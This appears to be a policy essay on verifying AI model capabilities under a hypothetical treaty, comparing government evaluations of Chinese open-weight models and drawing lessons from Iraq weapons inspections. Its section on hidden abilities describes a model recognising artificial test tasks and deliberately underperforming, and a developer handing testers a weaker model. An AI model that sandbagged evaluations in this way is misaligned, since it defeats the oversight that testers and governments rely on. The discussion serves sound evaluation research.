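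The two-month gap was CAISI's reading of the scores, however, and DeepSeek itself estimated a larger one. In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek claimed to match GPT-5.4 in programming competitions but conceded that V4 Pro and other open models still lagged behind closed ones as coding agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. The programmer Simon Willison quotes another passage, which puts V4 behind the leading models "by approximately 3 to 6 months". CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, considered that broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month American lead. DeepSeek's own estimate was therefore much closer to CAISI's eight months than the two-month figure was.

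UK AISI tested only cyber abilities. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), V4 Pro did about as well on 70 short tasks as Opus 4.5, a model five months older. It did worse on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test it scored below Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best cyber models even when new. UK AISI's headline figure of a four-to-seven-month lag fits GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, better than it fits V4 Pro.

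Epoch AI (2026) found an average gap of four months for the most capable open-weight models since January 2026, using an index that combines many tests.

| Source | What it compared | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro on standard reasoning tests | 3 to 6 |
| CAISI | V4 Pro in five subject areas | About 8 |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro on short cyber tasks | 5 |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro on a long simulated attack | More than 7 |
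| Epoch AI | Average for leading open models since January 2026 | 4 |

Most of these figures can be true together. A model can be five months behind at short hacking exercises and eight months behind overall, and an average for several models can differ from the figure for one of them. Epoch AI's own *Open-weight models* reports a longer gap on a narrower test, with open models trailing by about seven months at reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

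Months are also a poor unit for measuring how far one model trails another, because developers release models irregularly. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). It was five months behind if Gemini 3 Pro counts as its equal, and more than eight if GPT-5 does. A difference of a point or two, well within the index's margin of error, can add three months to the gap.

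### How CAISI turns many tests into one number

CAISI uses an approach based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. It treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. From the record of which models solved which tasks, it estimates an ability θ for every model and a difficulty δ for every task. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the two:

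p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore solves it half the time. CAISI converts ability into points, on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance means odds of 1.)

V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999. The 199-point difference means that V4 Pro's odds of solving a task are lower by a factor of 10^(199/400), or about 3.1. V4 Pro would succeed about 24% of the time on a task that Opus 4.6 solves half the time, and about 74% of the time on a task that Opus 4.6 solves 90% of the time. The strongest model in the comparison, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. V4 Pro would have only about a 7% chance on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time.

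The two models' percentages on a whole test are usually closer than this, because most tests include some tasks that both models can do easily and others that neither can do.

CAISI scored V4 Pro at 800, with a margin of error of 28 points either way, so a treaty threshold of 780 would fall within that margin. The small American model GPT-5.4 mini scored 749, with a margin of 46. If the two errors are independent, the 51-point difference between the models has a margin of about 54, so CAISI's data can't firmly establish which is better.

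A single ability score also hides a model's particular strengths. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests but clearly lost to it on hacking, programming and abstract puzzles. A treaty about cyberattacks would need a separate cyber score, which CAISI has since started to produce.

CAISI also has to decide how much each test counts. It gives equal weight to five areas (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), then divides each area's weight equally among its tests. In the V4 Pro results, abstract reasoning has one test and mathematics has three, so the abstract reasoning test counts three times as much as any one mathematics test. The table shows roughly how much the weighting matters by giving Opus 4.6's average lead over V4 Pro in percentage points. It uses plain averages of CAISI's percentages, which are cruder than CAISI's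 actual method.

| Tests included | Each area counts equally | Each test counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 7.7 | 4.8 |
| Seven, without the two held-out tests | 4.0 | 1.4 |

The lead shrinks by about four-fifths from the first figure to the last, although the models' answers don't change. No weighting is correct for every purpose. States would have to agree on one before anyone ran the tests, because afterwards each would know which weighting suited it.

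### Secret tests and chosen comparisons

The two held-out tests are ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract puzzles, and only a few outside parties may have seen the questions. In PortBench, CAISI's own test, a model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language. CAISI keeps PortBench private so that developers can't train their models on it.

Some evidence suggests that keeping a test secret matters. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing real software bugs, but by 16 on PortBench, which is not public. DeepSeek may have trained V4 Pro on material resembling the public test, deliberately or not. But secrecy can't account for all of the difference, because the two tests also demand different skills, and V4 Pro trailed by 14 points on CAISI's hacking test, whose challenges are public.

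Without the PortBench questions, neither DeepSeek nor a third country can check DeepSeek's score. CAISI has promised to publish a detailed description of the test, which would help people judge whether it is sensible but would not let them repeat it.

The choice of comparison models raises a similar problem. CAISI calls V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, but its main table of results leaves GPT-5 out, so a reader can't compare the two test by test. For its cost comparison, CAISI excluded American models that were much weaker or much more expensive per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, but a different rule for choosing the American model could have changed that result.

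Critics also doubt CAISI's motives. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and prefers the index from Artificial Analysis, a private testing company, as an independent measure. American officials have given critics some reason for doubt. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

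CAISI responds that it committed to its set of tests in advance and did not select them by their results. If so, it did not seek out tests that V4 Pro would fail. But they may still not be the right tests, and outsiders have to take CAISI's word for the commitment. CAISI could easily let outsiders verify it by publishing a digital fingerprint of the test list beforehand and the list itself afterwards. The tests also change over time. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, published in July, cover four areas and leave out abstract reasoning, so the gaps it measured for the two models aren't strictly comparable.

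A treaty would also reverse the incentive that critics worry about. American officials may now like to hear that Chinese models are weak. If a high score violated the treaty, an American government that wanted to accuse China would prefer to hear that Chinese models were strong. C therefore can't learn much from CAISI's past results about how far to trust it in a treaty dispute, whichever way those results lean.

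### Where two governments agreed

Z.ai, another Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found its cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, a model four months older. UK AISI used different tests and found the same on its short cyber tasks. On the longer simulated attacks, UK AISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI considers the result from the longer attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks.

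This is probably the best evidence so far that separate testers can reach the same conclusion about a model's dangerous abilities. But the testers weren't completely independent. Their governments are allies, CAISI runs its agent tests on UK AISI's Inspect software, and neither had an obvious reason to want a different answer from the other's.

Estimates of GLM-5.2's overall ability varied more. CAISI matched it with GPT-5.2, a gap of six months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used Artificial Analysis's index to match it with GPT-5.4, a gap of 3.4 months. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

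Testers who start with the same files may still test slightly different versions of a model. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which stores the model's numbers less precisely, because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own customers. To check that compression hadn't seriously harmed the model's performance, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests of science and mathematics. It still warned that testing the same model through Z.ai's own service might give different results.

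CAISI ran a similar check on V4 Pro, and the results suggest where testers are likely to disagree. *Model Drop*, a newsletter post, lists DeepSeek's own scores. DeepSeek reported 90.1% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam, and CAISI got 90%. The gap was wider on SWE-bench Verified, where DeepSeek reported 80.6% and CAISI got 74%. CAISI's scores on that test tend to be lower than other testers', and it attributes this to differences in the instructions, the surrounding software and how much text the model may process.

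Testers have few such choices to make when they give a model an exam question, but many when the model has to plan, use tools and recover from mistakes. The most worrying cyber abilities involve this second kind of task. In the invented dispute, A and B could easily agree on how well B's model answers questions about computer security but disagree on whether it can break into a network.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

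In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested a model together, Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot had released it on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July.

The testers used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and scores how far the model gets in turning each one into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives an average of 76.2% for the top American models. The most serious stage is running code of the attacker's choice on the target. Kimi K3 never reached it, while the leading American models reached it in an average of 20 of the 41 cases.

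The testers also tried Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 restricted which tests the two bodies could run for their joint report. They estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so that estimate has a wider margin of error than those for other models. They also didn't name the American models behind the averages. Anyone checking the comparison would have to guess which models these were, and would need versions with some safeguards switched off, which the public can't get.

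GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July report, with a standard error of 0.9 points, and 24% in the joint report about two weeks later. The difference is small and may come from a different setting. The testers could see it only because they included a model they had tested before, much as seismologists calibrate their instruments on explosions of known size. A treaty's testers could include a few agreed open-weight models in each round of testing for the same purpose.

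The joint test showed that two governments can combine their methods and sign one set of results, but not that they would have got the same results separately. GLM-5.2 is better evidence for that. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published Kimi K3's weights, so anyone with enough computing power, including Chinese researchers, can now repeat the public part of the test.

A wider group of governments is working on common methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to UK AISI, the network met in Seoul in July to continue setting out best practice. China was not a founding member, so it would have to agree separately to the network's methods before they could be used to settle a dispute about a Chinese model.

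### The scoring rule can decide the verdict

Suppose the second rule of the invented treaty used The Last Ones as its agreed test, and that Kimi K3 was B's model. Whether B had to give notice would depend on how the negotiators had worded the line:

- If the line was "completes the attack at least once in ten attempts", Kimi K3 is above it.
- If it was "completes the attack in most attempts", Kimi K3 is well below it.
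- If it was "gets more than halfway on average", Kimi K3 is just above it, at step 17 of 32.

Chance can also make testers disagree. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten, a second laboratory that made ten attempts would have about a 35% chance of seeing no successes. It could then honestly report that the model never completed the attack, even though the first laboratory had honestly reported that it did. More attempts would reduce this problem, but each one can use up to 100 million tokens.

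The budget can matter as much as the wording. UK AISI gives every model the same number of tokens, but token prices differ widely between models. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker with $85 could therefore make about 71 attempts with V4 Pro. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of success, the attacker would have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. A limit on tokens therefore makes V4 Pro look less dangerous than a limit on money would.

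The software around the model, often called a harness, can have the same effect. It may partly explain why DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 Pro on SWE-bench Verified while CAISI got 74%. A treaty line at 77% would fall between the two scores. Suppose B's model scored 60% with a standard harness and 90% with one its developer designed for it. The lower score would be fairer for comparing developers, because every model would be tested with the same harness, but the higher score would be closer to the capability a treaty is meant to limit.

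METR had a related difficulty with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In June it gave three different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on the scoring rule, and did not consider the figures robust.

An index can also change while the models stay the same. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's index, scored 47, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the leading public model, scored 65. American companies had released better models, but Artificial Analysis had also changed its methods, and Chinese models did slightly worse on the tests it added. A treaty that referred to a live index would in effect let a private company change the treaty's threshold.

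### When a low score hides an ability

Disagreements over scoring at least concern results that both sides can see. A model may also have an ability that no tester brings out.

When testers disagree about what a model can do, the usual reason is weak elicitation. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a short prompt that Z.ai recommends, which mainly tells the model how to lay out its answer. If formatting instructions matter that much in mathematics, weeks of work on tools and instructions could make a large difference in hacking. UK AISI says it made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. A state that wanted a low score could understate its own model's abilities by far more.

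Safeguards can lower a score too. V4 Pro sometimes refused UK AISI's tasks, so the testers asked again until it complied. For its capability tests, CAISI used American models with some protections switched off, but it did not remove any model's trained tendency to refuse. Anyone with a model's weights can remove that tendency, so a serious test for a treaty would have to remove it as well.

The model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Test tasks often look artificial, with tidy instructions, made-up company names and a clear point at which the model has succeeded. A developer could train a model to fail whenever it sees such signs, or a model could learn to do so without anyone intending it. Testers can make tasks look more like ordinary work. If they have the weights, they can also briefly train the model on similar tasks. A sudden jump in its score would suggest that it already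 had the ability, because new skills usually take longer to learn. These methods make an ability harder to hide, but they can't guarantee that testers have found everything.

B could also hand over a weaker model than the one it uses. Digital fingerprints can confirm that every tester has the same open-weight files, but not that B uses that model itself. Testers can verify even less when they reach a model through the developer's servers, because the developer could switch models between the test and ordinary use. Kimi K3 allows a partial check, since testers could give its published weights and its hosted version the same tasks and see whether the results differ by more than chance would explain.

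Developers sometimes release a less dangerous model for good reasons. In October, Moonshot announced that it had removed hacking-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping general coding skills, because it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). This was responsible, but it makes Kimi K3.1 Pro a poor guide to how good a hacking model Moonshot could build. The same article describes draft Chinese export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws. If the final rules cover published weights, they could require Chinese developers to release models that are weaker at hacking than the ones they keep.

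### Models that nobody outside has

All these methods require a model to test. CAISI's chart of the gap between the United States and China compares only models that the public can use. Epoch AI's table includes Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, a system dated 8 May 2026, but marks it "Unreleased" and leaves its score blank.

If developers in both countries kept each new model private for six months, the gap between their public models would still be about the same as the real gap, although both countries would be further ahead than outsiders could tell. If only one country's developers did so, the measured gap would be off by six months. That error would be almost as large as the gap CAISI measured for V4 Pro, and better scoring would not reveal it.

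In the invented dispute, B's security service uses the model internally. A would need a stolen copy to run the agreed cyber tests unless B gave testers access, either voluntarily or under a treaty. With a copy, A's testers could learn as much as CAISI learned about V4 Pro. They would then have to persuade C that the files came from B and that nobody in A had altered them.

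## Iraq, 1991 to 2004: intelligence and inspectors compared

In early 2003, the members of the UN Security Council had to choose between two accounts of Iraq's weapons. The American and British governments, relying largely on their own intelligence, said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build a nuclear one. UN inspectors in Iraq were looking for all three and not finding them. The inspectors were much closer to the truth. But before 1991, inspectors and intelligence agencies had both missed most of a real nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, and the memory of that failure helped cause the American and British error in 2003.

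### The programme that everyone missed

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material, mostly reactor fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, and found it in order. The secret work took place at undeclared sites and in parts of Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not visit. One of Iraq's methods for enriching uranium used enormous magnets. The United States had tried this method in the 1940s and dropped it as inefficient, so Western analysts were not looking for it.

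Foreign intelligence agencies did little better. When the Gulf War air campaign began in January 1991, the American target list included two nuclear sites. Inspectors eventually identified more than 20, according to the Gulf War Air Power Survey, a study for the US Air Force.

After Iraq lost the war, the Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA ran the nuclear inspections, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), ran the rest. Inspectors could go anywhere, but their first nuclear inspection revealed no weapons programme. According to Powell (2003), in *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council*, a defector exposed the programme in May 1991. In late June, inspectors followed trucks leaving a military site near Fallujah and photographed their loads while Iraqi guards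 fired warning shots. The trucks were carrying parts of the magnets used to enrich uranium. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme in July, and in September another team found documents on bomb design in a Baghdad office building.

Inspectors needed both the defector, who told them what to look for, and the photographs, which made his account very hard for Iraq to deny.

UNSCOM exposed the biological weapons programme more slowly. Its inspectors learned from foreign suppliers that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had made biological weapons, after four years of denials.

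By the late 1990s, the inspectors had dismantled most of what they had found. The Arms Control Association notes that the IAEA removed all the known material that Iraq could have used in a nuclear weapon. In February 1999 the agency reported no sign that Iraq could produce significant amounts of such material itself, but added that it could not be absolutely certain, because Iraq might have hidden something.

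One remaining problem was that Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 and could not later produce good records of having done so. The inspectors therefore kept a list of "unaccounted for" items. For each kind of weapon, they took what Iraq had made or imported and subtracted what it had used or could prove it had destroyed. Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003) gives an example. Iraq claimed to have destroyed 157 bombs designed to carry biological agents. Excavations accounted for 128, leaving 29 that might have been in a warehouse or in fragments too small to count. The million or so AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten could not place are unaccounted for in the same sense.

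### The accusations and the search

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years. The IAEA kept studying satellite images and other information, but wrote in its *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) that this was "no substitute for on-site inspections".

In September 2002, while Congress was debating war, several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint judgement by the American intelligence agencies. The agencies had never produced one devoted to these Iraqi weapons, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report. They finished the estimate in about three weeks.

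The declassified findings are in the National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002). The agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and was continuing all its weapons programmes, including the nuclear one. They had moderate confidence that it did not yet have a nuclear weapon but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009. Powell presented the American case to the Security Council on 5 February 2003.

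By then inspectors were back, under a Council resolution that gave Iraq a last chance to disarm. Mohamed ElBaradei led the IAEA. Hans Blix, who had run the IAEA when it missed Iraq's nuclear programme, led UNSCOM's successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) counts more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites by the end of February. Its next report put the final total at 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of them new. The IAEA carried out another 237 inspections at 148 locations, some of which are also in UNMOVIC's count. Together the two bodies averaged almost nine inspections a day for 111 days.

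The inspectors left on 18 March, and the invasion began the next day. The United States then created the Iraq Survey Group to find the weapons. The group had more than a thousand people, including British and Australian staff, and could question captured officials and read captured files. It published its main report in autumn 2004.

| Accusation | US estimate, October 2002 | Powell, February 2003 | Inspectors, March 2003 | Iraq Survey Group, 2004 |
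|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium tubes for enriching uranium | "Compelling evidence" for most agencies; two disagreed | Most US experts believed it; others did not | Unlikely | The tubes were for rockets |
| Uranium from Niger | An unconfirmed foreign report, with no confidence level | Left out | The documents were forged | No evidence that Iraq sought foreign uranium after 1991 |
| Mobile biological weapons plants | Stated as fact | "We know" of at least seven | None found | No evidence that they existed |
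| Chemical weapons | High confidence that Iraq had some, probably 100 to 500 tonnes | A "conservative estimate" of 100 to 500 tons | No significant quantities found, but old gaps in the accounts remained | Iraq destroyed its stocks in 1991 and did not resume production |

The Iraq Survey Group worked for the governments that had made the accusations, so it had no obvious reason to clear Iraq. Its conclusions are therefore more convincing than if they had come from a critic of the war.

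### Tubes and uranium

Everyone agreed that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, since the United States had examined some that never reached Baghdad. They disagreed about what the tubes were for. The tubes might serve as rotors for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it very fast, or as bodies for small artillery rockets, as Iraq said.

Powell said the tubes' tolerances (how far their dimensions could depart from the design) were far stricter than the United States required for comparable rockets, and that Iraq kept tightening the specifications. The Energy Department, which had the government's centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were probably not for centrifuges. The State Department's intelligence bureau also thought rockets were much more likely, partly because Iraq wanted so many tubes and did so little to hide the purchases. Powell compared the tubes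 to American rockets even though, according to the Senate committee, the bureau had warned him before his speech that one such rocket, the Mark 66, used the same alloy with similar tolerances.

The IAEA could go to Iraq and ask for the paperwork. *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, ElBaradei's statement to the Council on 7 March, describes what IAEA staff had learned from design documents, purchase records, committee minutes, samples and interviews. Iraqi engineers had set the first tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets. Their copies did not work well, the project kept stalling, and one committee after another changed the specifications. These difficulties apparently led to the tighter tolerances that Powell found suspicious.

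Iraq had supplied most of these papers and could have doctored them. But the IAEA had checked them against other evidence, and its centrifuge specialists thought it highly unlikely that Iraq could have redesigned the tubes for enrichment.

The uranium accusation was easier to test. The American estimate mentioned a foreign intelligence report that Niger had planned to send Iraq uranium, in a deal that could reach 500 tons. The agencies left this out of their key judgments, and the State Department's intelligence bureau called the claims about African uranium "highly dubious" in an annex. President George W. Bush nevertheless told Congress in January 2003 that the British government had learned of Iraqi attempts to buy uranium in Africa.

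The IAEA received copies of the documents describing the supposed sale in February. It compared their format, contents and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's government and concluded, with the agreement of outside experts, that they were forgeries. American officials had had copies since the previous October. A national agency could have made this check on its own, with no inspector in Iraq.

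The forgery disproved one reported sale, but the IAEA added that it did not prove Iraq had never sought uranium. Lord Butler's 2004 review of the intelligence judged the British claim well-founded because it rested on other reports, about an Iraqi official's visit to Niger in 1999. Iraq had told the IAEA about this visit and denied that it concerned uranium. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence to support the claim, but Britain never withdrew it.

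### Trucks and chemical stocks

Powell's most vivid accusation was that Iraq made biological weapons in trucks and railway wagons. He cited four human sources, mainly an engineer who said he had supervised one of these mobile plants and had been present when an accident killed twelve technicians.

This was Curveball, the defector mentioned earlier. German intelligence was handling him and passed his reports to the Americans, who could not question him properly until 2004. A presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman reported in 2005 that almost all the American intelligence on mobile plants had come from him, and that he had invented it. Powell's fourth source was a defector whom the US Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled a fabricator in May 2002, but the warning did not reach the people preparing the speech. The four sources therefore corroborated the story less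 than they appeared to.

It is hard to prove that the suspected trucks did not exist. Powell said there were perhaps 18 of them among the many thousands of trucks on Iraq's roads, and asked how long inspectors would need to find one. Blix reported in UNMOVIC's briefing of 7 March that his teams had seen mobile food-testing laboratories, mobile workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment, but nothing banned.

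One part of Curveball's story could be checked. He had described trucks driving through a particular building near Baghdad. According to the Robb-Silberman commission, satellite images showed a wall blocking the route. Analysts suggested the wall was temporary and meant to deceive them. When UNMOVIC inspectors visited on 9 February, four days after Powell's speech, they found the wall was permanent.

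After the invasion, American and Kurdish forces found two suspicious trailers. In May 2003, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency judged that they were mobile biological weapons plants, in an evaluation included in a National Security Archive collection. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the trailers were for producing hydrogen for weather balloons. The first examiners had the trailers in their possession but still misidentified them, because they expected to find weapons plants.

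The chemical accusation relied partly on the list of unaccounted-for items. Powell mentioned 6,500 missing bombs that, by UNMOVIC's figures, could have held about 1,000 tons of agent. But after the war, Blix warned in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (2003) against assuming that a weapon existed just because nobody could account for it.

The American agencies also had satellite photographs. Powell showed one of a munitions depot at Taji and identified a vehicle there as a decontamination truck, which he called a sure sign of chemical weapons. Such trucks could also carry water for fighting fires. A later picture showed the truck gone and inspectors arriving, and Powell suggested that someone had tipped Iraq off. UNMOVIC reported that it had never seen convincing evidence that Iraq knew where its inspectors were going.

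During 2002, analysts saw increasing activity at suspected chemical sites in Iraq. The Robb-Silberman commission found that American satellites had also been photographing those sites more often. At least some of the apparent increase therefore came from the extra pictures. Anyone using satellite images to count deliveries at a rival's data centre could make the same mistake.

UNMOVIC took more than 200 chemical samples, and the results available by the end of February were consistent with Iraq's declarations. It also found a small number of undeclared empty chemical warheads, but these were apparently made before 1990 and did not point to a current stockpile.

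### How the agencies went wrong

The three inquiries largely agreed about the cause. The Senate committee found that analysts began by assuming that Iraq had weapons and then read ambiguous evidence as confirmation. They saw reports of weapons as consistent with this assumption, and when inspectors found nothing, they took it as evidence that Iraq was good at hiding things. As a result, almost nothing Iraq could have done would have counted in its favour.

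Analysts had missed Iraq's bomb programme before 1991 and did not want to miss another, which made this worse. Butler's review described a tendency to overreact to earlier mistakes, so that worst-case estimates lost their caveats and became "prevailing wisdom". The assumption that Iraq still had weapons was reasonable at first, since Iraq had lied for years. The analysts' mistake was not seriously asking what the evidence would look like if Iraq had destroyed its weapons and kept poor records.

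Powell played an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi commander told another to remove references to "nerve agents" from wireless instructions, and he took this as confirmation that Iraq had nerve agents. Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray, who studied captured Iraqi files and interviewed Iraqi leaders for the US military, concluded in 2006 that the order was part of an effort to comply with the UN's demands. Such an order can sound much the same whether a country is removing every trace of an old programme or hiding a current one.

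Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programmes. After defecting in 1995, he told UN inspectors that he had ordered the destruction of all Iraq's chemical weapons. Powell credited his defection with forcing Iraq to admit that it had made VX, a nerve agent, but did not mention this testimony. Kamel could have been lying, but he had no obvious reason to reveal old programmes while protecting a current stockpile.

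Doubts then disappeared as the findings moved from the analysts to the public. The classified estimate prefaced its figure for chemical weapons with the words "although we have little specific information on Iraq's CW stockpile". Powell gave the same figure without the warning and called it conservative. *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, another chapter of the Senate report, compares the estimate with the public version released three days later. The committee found that the public version had dropped many of the phrases marking statements as judgements and did not identify the agencies that disagreed about the tubes. Readers could therefore learn that some specialists disagreed, but not that these included the government's own centrifuge experts.

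Neither the Senate committee nor the Robb-Silberman commission found that officials had pressured analysts into changing their conclusions. They did not settle whether political leaders had presented those conclusions honestly, a question outside the commission's mandate.

The national agencies did get some things about Iraq right. The Energy Department was right about the tubes, and the State Department's bureau was right about both the tubes and the African uranium. The agencies were also right that Iraq's new missiles broke the UN's range limit of 150 kilometres. UNMOVIC asked experts from six countries to check one of them, the Al Samoud 2, and the experts agreed. Inspectors had supervised the destruction of about 70 of these missiles before they left. But other governments could not tell in February 2003 which of the American claims were sound, because they had not seen most of the evidence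 or the full dissents.

### The case for doubting the inspectors

The inspectors had not declared Iraq free of banned weapons. ElBaradei reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, but the IAEA said it needed another two to three months to give credible assurance, and even that would carry some uncertainty. Blix also wanted months rather than weeks. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a working document of 6 March, ran to 173 pages.

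Supporters of the war could also point out that inspectors had been fooled before. In his reply to the IAEA on 7 March, Powell (2003) claimed that in 1991 the agency had been days away from concluding that Iraq had no nuclear programme. This was a fair warning against relying on an early clean report, but it was less persuasive as an argument about 2003, when inspectors had far more access, twelve years of knowledge about Iraq and new tools for detecting nuclear work.

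Iraq also cooperated only partly. UNMOVIC wrote that Iraq was generally helpful in opening sites but much less helpful in resolving old questions. Iraqi scientists were reluctant to speak without a government witness or a tape recorder. In all, UNMOVIC asked for private interviews with 54 people and obtained 14. Even those might not have been candid, since Blix thought Saddam's rule influenced all of them.

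The inspectors' access probably depended on the threat of war. Blix said that access was much better than in the 1990s, which "may well be due to the strong outside pressure". The United States and Britain had a large army near Iraq's borders and could not keep it there indefinitely. If they had sent it home, Iraq might have started obstructing the inspectors again. This is a good reason not to treat inspection as an easy substitute for pressure. But it does not support the claims about weapons, and the pressure was still working when the inspectors left.

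The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam wanted to recover the ability to make banned weapons once sanctions ended, and that he had let doubts persist partly to deter Iran. These findings support people who distrusted his intentions, but not the governments' claim that he already had the weapons.

The inspectors had missed some weapons too. Between 2004 and 2011, American and Iraqi troops came across roughly 5,000 old chemical munitions, according to a 2014 investigation by *The New York Times*. All dated from before 1991, and many were corroded. They were dangerous to the soldiers who handled them but were not the active stockpile that Powell had described.

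### What intelligence did for the inspectors

The strongest comparison comes from the places where inspectors followed up intelligence. UNMOVIC received potentially relevant information from about a dozen governments and used much of it. In one case, inspectors acting on a tip searched an Iraqi scientist's home and found about 2,000 pages of documents, some about uranium enrichment. Powell presented the find as "dramatic confirmation" of American reports.

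The intelligence tip had correctly identified where the papers were hidden, and inspectors could then check whether they supported the accusation. The IAEA found that they concerned pre-1991 work on enriching uranium with lasers. The papers did not change the agency's view of that programme or show that Iraq had resumed it.

Other leads produced less. Blix told the BBC in June 2003 that intelligence had led his teams to find anything in only three cases, none of which involved weapons of mass destruction. He had said that March that he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors. The IAEA also complained that governments gave it limited information it could act on, though they gave more towards the end.

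The failed searches should have made the American government less confident. If its agencies knew where the weapons were, at least some of their best leads should have taken inspectors to them. The weapons might have been moved, or the agencies might have been holding back information to protect their sources, but each failed search made these explanations less convincing. American officials mostly treated the failures as evidence about the inspectors rather than about their own sources.

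### Whom other governments believed

Powell's presentation did not win over the Council. France, Russia and China wanted inspections to continue, and on 17 March the United States, Britain and Spain gave up on a draft resolution that would have cleared the way for war. Iraq's ambassador complained in a letter that Powell had spoken for 90 minutes, while he had been given seven to reply (Aldouri, 2003). This made the inspectors' reports more important, because they gave governments a reason to doubt Powell's claims without having to believe Iraq.

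Governments' views of the evidence are hard to separate from their views of the war. France and Germany opposed an invasion, but their own intelligence services also suspected that Iraq had some banned weapons. The agreement among intelligence services was weaker evidence than it looked, because they shared reports and all relied on the same UN list of missing items. Curveball's story, for example, could reach several governments without a second witness. If A's allies supported its accusation against B, country C would need to know whether they had separate evidence or had only read A's.

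Inspectors would probably get much less access in an AI dispute than they had in Iraq. The Security Council could impose inspections on Iraq because it had lost a war and was under sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto a resolution imposing AI inspections. Both would have to agree to reciprocal access, and some countries would still distrust the inspectors, as Iraq did after the United States used UNSCOM for its own spying.

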